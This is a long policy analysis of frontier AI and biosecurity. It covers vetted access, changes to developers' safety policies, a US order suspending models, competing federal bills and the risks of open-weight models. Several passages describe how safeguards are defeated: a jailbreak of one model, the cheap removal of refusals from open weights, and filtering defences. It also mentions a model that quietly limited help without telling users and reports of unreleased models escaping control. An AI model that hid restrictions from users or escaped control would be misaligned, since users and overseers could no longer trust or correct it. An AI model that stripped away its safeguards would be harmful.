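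Institutions that OpenAI accepts get a less restricted version of its services for approved purposes. These include developing treatments, vaccines and diagnostic tests, analysing biological data, supporting laboratory research and working on biosecurity. Teaching also qualifies if an institution supervises it. Scientists without an institution have no obvious way to get this access.

The declarations are a weak point, as are the DNA suppliers' statements under the 2024 screening framework. A false declaration breaches the institution's contract, but OpenAI can act on the breach only if it discovers it. OpenAI's review of an institution's controls may catch some false declarations, but it relies partly on documents the applicant supplies.

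Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work, and the company decides whom to admit. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company developed its biology access programme with the US government. When Anthropic verifies an individual for any of its services, it asks for government-issued photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name and other identifying details.

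The people involved in the September cases were real scientists, so proof of identity would not have settled those cases. The chikungunya application shows that a company also needs to know who is behind a project and what the project is meant to produce. Universities could vouch for applicants, as *Know your scientist* proposes for biological design tools. AI companies would still have to monitor the accounts, because an approved researcher can start a new project or share a password.

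### Companies that rewrite their own limits

Everything described so far depends on policies that the companies can change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the tests on an earlier Mythos model, explains that under the new policy Anthropic also relies less on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

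Anthropic later reworded CB-2 as well. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older definition was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published twelve days before the one for Mythos 5, describes the change as a clarification.

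The new wording may have affected the decision on Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the model can probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons, which sounds close to the older definition, but that it cannot replace most of the best specialists. Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before its strongest model fell just below it, which invites suspicion even if the company had good reasons.

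Outsiders have few ways to check such a decision. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risk and had relied heavily on subjective judgments. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had the consulting firm Deloitte run a panel of biological defence specialists, and outside experts graded some exercises. But Anthropic chose the tests, and one of its officers made the final decision.

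There is a case for the flexible policy. A company with a fixed threshold may be tempted to do nothing until a model crosses it, and biology tests become outdated quickly. If one careful developer pauses, users may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also tightened its protections for Fable 5 without having found that the model reached CB-2. This shows that a company can do more than its policy requires, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the next model, when competition may be stronger or the classifiers may drive away more customers. An independent evaluator who could see the full test results would at least make it harder for a company to lower a limit quietly.

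### Who gets the strongest models

Vetted access also lets a few companies decide which scientists may use the best tools. Anthropic has its own interest in that decision. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), the company has built a laboratory near San Francisco and bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Its protein designers say Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster. Safeguards on Fable 5 kept ordinary customers from using it for drug development. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, but a biotechnology firm refused access might still wonder whether Anthropic was concerned about safety or competition.

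A dispute over AI research shows why this worry is reasonable. At its launch, Fable 5 limited its help with building competing language models and did not tell users it was doing so. Anthropic estimated this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the restriction visible. Users can challenge a restriction only if they know about it. For biology, clear admission rules, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce the scope for favouritism. Governments could take over the vetting, but this would give them power over research too. The US government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily.

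A different approach is to give defenders access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities became widely available. Anthropic later extended the project to around 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Fable 5 followed, with its safeguards, about two months after Mythos Preview.

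In biology, the first users could be vaccine developers, public health laboratories and the makers of DNA screening software. Choosing them for their role in defence would be easier to justify than choosing them because they are large customers, though someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender. A two-month lead would suit screening companies, which can release a software update as soon as they find a weakness. Vaccine developers need far longer to test and manufacture a product, so a lead long enough to help them would also make other biologists wait much longer.

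## Laws that require incident reports and let a government stop a model

In June 2026, American officials used export controls to stop two AI models because they had no law made for that purpose. Export controls require a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. Since then, the FRONTIER Act has been proposed in the House of Representatives, and Anthropic, which made both models, has drafted a rival bill. Each would create a legal way to stop a dangerous model and would require outside evaluators to report what they find.

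### The export-control order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of its concern.

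An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The department's export powers normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but neither Anthropic nor the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, names the statute behind this order. The firm calls it the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if the person is in California, which is how the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

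The stated concern was cyberattacks, not biology. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which officials described only verbally. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking the model to read software and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor, already known and ones other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the order contained no evidence against its account.

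A ban on use by foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of sorting users by nationality. Sorting them would have been hard. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies also build models into sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents, and the person behind a request may be a foreign employee or contractor whom Anthropic has never dealt with.

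The government relaxed the order in stages, letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

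The episode showed that a government can stop a model within hours if the model runs on a company's servers. It also showed the drawbacks of using a law written for another purpose. Export controls restrict access by nationality, so the order as written would have cut off an allied vaccine laboratory and left an American criminal with full access. Anthropic had to comply before it saw any written evidence, and it got its models back through a private deal that does not bind other developers. Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI that Europe depends on.

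A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls the result a de facto licensing regime and argues that Congress urgently needs to write a proper one, whether or not this order was wise. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

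President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier. It lets developers offer a "covered frontier model" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. According to the website TensorFeed, the review focuses on cybersecurity and national security. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, but the White House withdrew it on 28 May, hours before the planned signing, after calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

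The scheme is voluntary, so a company can decline to take part and can presumably release a model that reviewers dislike. Officials learn about a model early, but the scheme gives them no power to stop it. They would have to use another law to do that, as they did in June.

Prior testing did not protect Anthropic either. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". After seeing a rival lose its best product for 18 days, a company will find such a request hard to refuse, even if the executive order gives it a choice.

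### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced, with Trahan as a cosponsor, a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, license evaluators and receive reports. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November.

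Less is known about Anthropic's bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story from October, relays Politico's description of it. A company spokesperson said the bill represents proposals from the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework is therefore the best available guide to what Politico did not describe, though the bill may differ.

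| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for large and very large developers | Framework: models above 10²⁵ operations, if the developer has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Tests | Large developers publish how they test for catastrophic risk, and the government sets minimum requirements | Framework: tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research |
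| Independent evaluators | Licensed by Commerce, compulsory for very large developers, reports at least every six months | Draft: registered with Commerce, paid by the developer but not according to the result |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | Framework: 15 days |
| Who may stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | Draft: a federal judge, at Commerce's request |
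| Proof needed | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for up to 45 days | Draft: a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from a listed cause |
| State law | Blocks new state duties on developers in three areas | Draft: overrides certain state laws |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would need a licensed evaluator, but large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published rules.

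Both proposals define mass harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they cover different causes. The FRONTIER Act covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Anthropic's draft, as Politico describes it, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. If that list is complete, a government could not use the draft to stop a model for helping someone make a nerve agent.

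The House bill does not count information that people can already get elsewhere, unless their only other source is another general-purpose AI model. A developer could not excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them too. This rule would have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other models could find the same software flaws.

Evaluators would see unredacted records and could question staff. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is difficult because a developer can promise very large benefits in medicine, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a pandemic. The bill would protect evaluators from most lawsuits. However, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out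 to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

The developer would choose and pay its evaluator. Anthropic warns in its framework of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act has rules on conflicts of interest but no random assignment. Instead, it requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether evaluators are independent of the industry.

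The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator. If everyone used all the time allowed, a law passed in spring 2027 would not guarantee an outside assessment until late 2028. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators within six months, although it acknowledges that there is not yet a mature body of them.

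### An evaluator finds help with a pathogen

Suppose a licensed evaluator is examining a released model from one of the largest developers. On Monday morning, the evaluator's biologists conclude that the model, even with its safeguards running, gives people with a basic science degree serious help with a dangerous pathogen, well beyond what they could find elsewhere.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must decide whether this is an "imminent catastrophic risk", a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to mass harm. The model's ability to help would probably not be enough on its own. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give such help and relies on safeguard classifiers to block it. Here the safeguards have failed, so the evaluator has good reason to find that the risk is imminent and catastrophic. If it does, it must refer the matter to the Secretary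 of Commerce as soon as practicable, and by Thursday morning at the latest. State attorneys general who have signed up for such referrals also receive it.

The Secretary can act the same day on a preliminary determination. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too immediate. The order could be narrow, for example barring unvetted users from asking about virology without restricting anyone else. Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days.

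The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The first order expires after 45 days at most. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

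The Act sets a slower process if the evaluator thinks the danger is serious but not imminent. Where the finding overturns an earlier favourable assessment, the evaluator has seven days to report it to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has a week to answer, and the evaluator has another week to judge the answer. During those weeks, the Act gives nobody the power to stop the model unless the Secretary considers the danger imminent.

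The outcome would also be different if the company's own staff had made the discovery. The bill's 72-hour rule applies to "critical safety incidents", which are stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of these four require no harm. But the list does not include a dangerous ability found in a test. The company would have to describe its risk assessments when it next released a model, but otherwise it could keep the finding to itself until the evaluator asked.

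Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to tell Commerce, but CNA reports that the period would start when the evaluator finished its assessment. If the biologists needed two more weeks to finish, Commerce might hear more than two weeks later than under the House bill. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model. Politico's description of the draft includes no deadline for the judge's ruling. The June framework suggests fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary restrictions that end unless a court upholds them.

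In either case the company could tighten its classifiers on Monday afternoon, before any official could act. The legal power matters mainly when the company disputes the finding or does not want to lose customers.

### Reporting duties already in law

Some developers already have to report incidents to a government.

| Law | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
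| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force |

California's law requires incident reports to go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York laws as the state statutes the FRONTIER Act is meant to override.

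The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without "undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on these models.

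A company that works in all these places must meet the shortest deadline, so from January most large developers will in practice have to be ready to report within 72 hours. A first report made that quickly will often be incomplete or wrong, which is why the FRONTIER Act lets companies amend theirs. Fifteen days would allow a more careful account, but that is a long time if someone has stolen the weights or is using a model to plan an attack.

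### Warnings between companies, and what stays secret

A report to a government does not reach the other companies whose models may have the same weakness. In the chikungunya case, other developers' models received the questions Claude had refused. A quick warning could have let those developers look for the same customer.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, so each company decides what to pass on. A company that admits a weakness gives its competitors information they could use against it.

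Companies that share information about customers may also worry about competition law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information on cyber threats without antitrust liability. The June discussion draft would have extended that law to 2035, but political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long renewal. The law's protection for sharing information on cyber threats may not cover a warning about a customer's work on bird flu. Anthropic's framework proposes a channel for developers to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models. Developers could use the same channel for warnings about biological threats if Congress gave those warnings similar legal protection.

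Some of this information has to stay secret. A report listing the questions that got past a classifier would show others what to ask, and a published ranking of models by how much they help with pathogens would help an attacker choose one. Details of how a company guards its weights would help thieves steal them. Naming a suspected customer could alert a criminal or ruin an innocent scientist.

The FRONTIER Act lets companies redact trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity details and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction in the published version. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can see the full text of evaluators' reports. If an official thinks a redaction in one of these reports goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The public cannot obtain the reports through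 freedom-of-information requests.

A company could use the broad phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" to hide a safeguard that works badly. Anthropic's framework has a useful check on this, since the evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they changed what readers would conclude. Governments can also keep too much secret. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish redacted final orders but not provisional ones, so officials could restrict a model for 45 days without telling the public why.

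### Who should write the safety standards

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would still write their own safety frameworks, which would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. In a letter of 16 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, twenty organisations and several individuals asked the Senate to go further, with compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies. They argue that companies were not fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that under voluntary transparency companies disclose only what they choose to.

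The White House has preferred to leave more to the industry. In its legislative framework of March 2026, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In September Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI executives on internal and external audits, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing".

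Government standards would stop a company from lowering a threshold just before its next model reaches it. Anthropic's rewording of its own limits invited the suspicion that it had done this. The main practical objection is that a fixed federal test would become outdated as quickly as existing biology tests have. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of the minimum requirements would partly address this, but only if the new office could hire people who understand the tests. Evaluators can revise their methods faster, but they depend on fees from the companies they judge.

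Critics of regulation worry about the burden on small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the House bill, replies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. He is mostly right, because few start-ups train models above 10²⁶ operations, though any that did would still have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents. The largest developers would face real costs, including penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules, but these would be small compared with what they spend on training.

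Both proposals' thresholds are aimed at general-purpose models from wealthy companies and would miss nearly all biological design tools. Training RFdiffusion, a protein design tool, took about 500,000 times fewer operations than the House bill's limit. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if cheaper training made smaller models dangerous. Anthropic's limit on operations is ten times lower, and its framework suggests adding a threshold based on what a model can do.

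### Whether states can go further

Congress has argued over state AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trump then demanded a single federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

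Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks cross state lines. OpenAI has made a similar proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then stop the states from adding to them.

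State politicians of both parties object to the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the state legislators who wrote to Congress against it. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had written a bill to require incident reports within 15 days. It passed a committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). His case supports the argument that states sometimes want to act when the federal government does not.

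The FRONTIER Act would limit state laws more narrowly than the June draft's freeze. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law. States would lose little on incident reports at first, since the federal deadline would match New York's and be stricter than California's general one. But they would lose the power to respond if the federal rules later proved too weak.

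Trahan's November outline would remove most of this objection. Its "floor preemption" would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. A 48-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one, but a state might allow more time and require a much fuller public report. Courts would probably have to settle such cases one by one, while companies waited to learn which rule applied.

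Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong law, but its draft would override some state laws, including California's. New York will give companies three days to report an incident. They would have 15 days if the draft overrides New York's law too and keeps the framework's deadline.

### Political use of the power to stop a model

The administration that issued the June order had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and designated it a supply-chain risk, which led business partners to reconsider their contracts. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation. Without a published finding, Anthropic's customers could not rule out that the June order was politically motivated, though these events don't prove that it was.

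The FRONTIER Act would make such an order harder to issue and easier to contest. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act. The June complaint probably would not meet that standard, since by Anthropic's account it concerned minor software flaws. But the Act limits only restrictions imposed for that reason, so an administration could use export controls again and cite some other threat to national security.

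The bill also gives the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, a lot of power at the start. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, and can choose the officer who hears the company's objection. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The June ban lasted 18 days, but a provisional order could last 45, long enough to ruin a product launch even if no final order follows.

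Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need a judge's approval to stop a model, so an official with a grudge would need evidence that persuades someone independent. This requirement would also slow the government's response when the danger is real. Judges know little about virology, and the government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a plot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that a bipartisan Senate agreement stalled partly because the company objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to block models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

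The two approaches could be combined. The Commerce Department could immediately stop a model for a few days, and the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's framework lists a version of this among its options. The combination would suit the pathogen case, in which the first days matter most, and would make it hard to impose a long ban without proof.

A power to stop models can also do harm if officials punish one developer and ignore the same fault in a friendlier one. The framework would require equal treatment of models with equal capabilities. That would be easier to enforce if evaluators tested all the leading models in the same way and at about the same time.

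Neither proposal will become law in 2026. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes, which include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Ted Lieu's competing AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

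Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto from a president who has dismissed calls to slow AI down. If a bill is changed to include stronger state powers and loses the support of its Republican author, it may therefore pass the House more easily but still fail to become law.

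## Models whose weights are published

The American order of June 2026 stopped Claude Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on Anthropic's own servers. No government could do the same to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Once they were published, a court could close Moonshot's website, but downloaded copies would keep working.

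### What the developer can no longer do

AI companies use safeguard classifiers, log conversations and ban accounts on their own systems. Someone who runs a published model on private hardware can avoid all of these measures, and the developer never learns what people ask the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could uncover the suspicious biology projects it reported in September partly because its models run on a closed system.

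In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that her team tested several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their trained refusals. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a name commonly used for versions that no longer refuse.

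Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident while leaving it just as useful, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the original.

The spread of open models therefore makes checks on DNA orders and chemical purchases more important.

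### How much time a restriction on closed models buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026, its *The Epoch Brief* reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

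Estimates of the lag in cyberattack skills are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate of four to seven months. All these figures are rough. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that such comparisons use simple set-ups instead of the programming tools that developers train their models to use. None is specific to biology.

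If biology follows the same pattern, an ability that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners in June 2026 would reach open models in about October with a four-month lag, or in January 2027 with a seven-month lag. A screening company could update its software in that time, but most governments would need longer to respond. The new American policy on DNA orders, for example, needs 340 days to take full effect, nearly three times the four-month lag. Restricting a closed model therefore helps mainly if others use those months to strengthen their defences. The lag would grow if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights.

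### Removing dangerous biology from the training text

A developer can try to make a model safe to publish by keeping it from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models they trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched the training text for words such as "pathogen" and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. A small AI classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

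The team measured hazardous knowledge with public questions on topics close to biological weapons, chosen because the answers are harmless in themselves. It left out questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, because a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test. In a harder format that kept the models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense did not noticeably fall.

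Developers can also suppress knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading method of this kind, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

| Test | Filtered training text | Suppression after training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Little hazardous knowledge | About as little |
| Further training on ordinary text | Protection held | Protection soon failed |
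| Further training on text about the hazardous topics | Protection held for up to 10,000 steps | Protection failed more than ten times sooner |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | The model used it | The model mostly failed to use it |

Each step is a small adjustment to the weights, and the 10,000 steps used about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, because anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They think suitable text would be harder to get. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The cost might stop a lone novice, but a state could easily pay it.

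The result for information in the prompt is more worrying, because many users now connect models to search tools. Combining filtering with suppression helped, but no defence the team tried withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the same sources without a model, so the model would add little. This argument is less reassuring about novices, who may find a paper but need a model to explain it.

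It is also uncertain whether filtering would work as well in a leading model. An open model that Alibaba released in July 2025 had 235 billion parameters, 34 times as many as the study's models, and a larger model may work out missing facts from the other biology it has learned. The study's models were not trained as chatbots, and the team tested them only with multiple-choice questions. Scale AI and its research partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in biological design tools trained without viral data, and that it may be recoverable.

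Several frontier developers had said by 2025 that they filter training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Buyers and regulators therefore have to trust the developers' claims. Filtering could also be useful for closed models, since a company could keep the dangerous material in a separate database and give the model access to it only when a vetted scientist is asking.

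### What tests of open models have shown

A useful test of an open model has to include altered versions, because users will alter the model. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, according to Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The altered model did not outperform OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what existing open models could do.

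*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open models and compared 37 families of models released between January 2025 and April 2026 with them. One family met all four, and most met none.

Public evidence on biology is especially limited for the leading Chinese models. The American and British governments tested Kimi K3 together, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks, on which K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models. No official assessment of its biological abilities appears to be public. Reflection's small planning exercise with novices found no material uplift from K3, but Reflection is a competitor and was testing its own model.

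Results from other fields suggest that some Chinese developers have put little effort into training their models to refuse harmful requests. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in an American government test, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This may not hold for biology, where a developer could have trained the model differently. Chinese developers recognise the danger. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' biological ability would soon reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

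### Proposed rules for release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). For an open model, testing would have to come before release, because a government that finds a problem later can only stop new downloads from official sites. The requirement would also have to apply abroad to have much effect, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin.

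A developer can also release a model in stages, first offering it as an online service, then watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights later. Moonshot's timetable for K3 left eleven days between the two stages, which is too short for a serious biology trial. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August.

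The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that antitrust law let American companies cooperate on security threats if they publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. This would address one obstacle to companies sharing warnings, but it depends on evaluators being willing to fail a model whose developer has already promised a release date.

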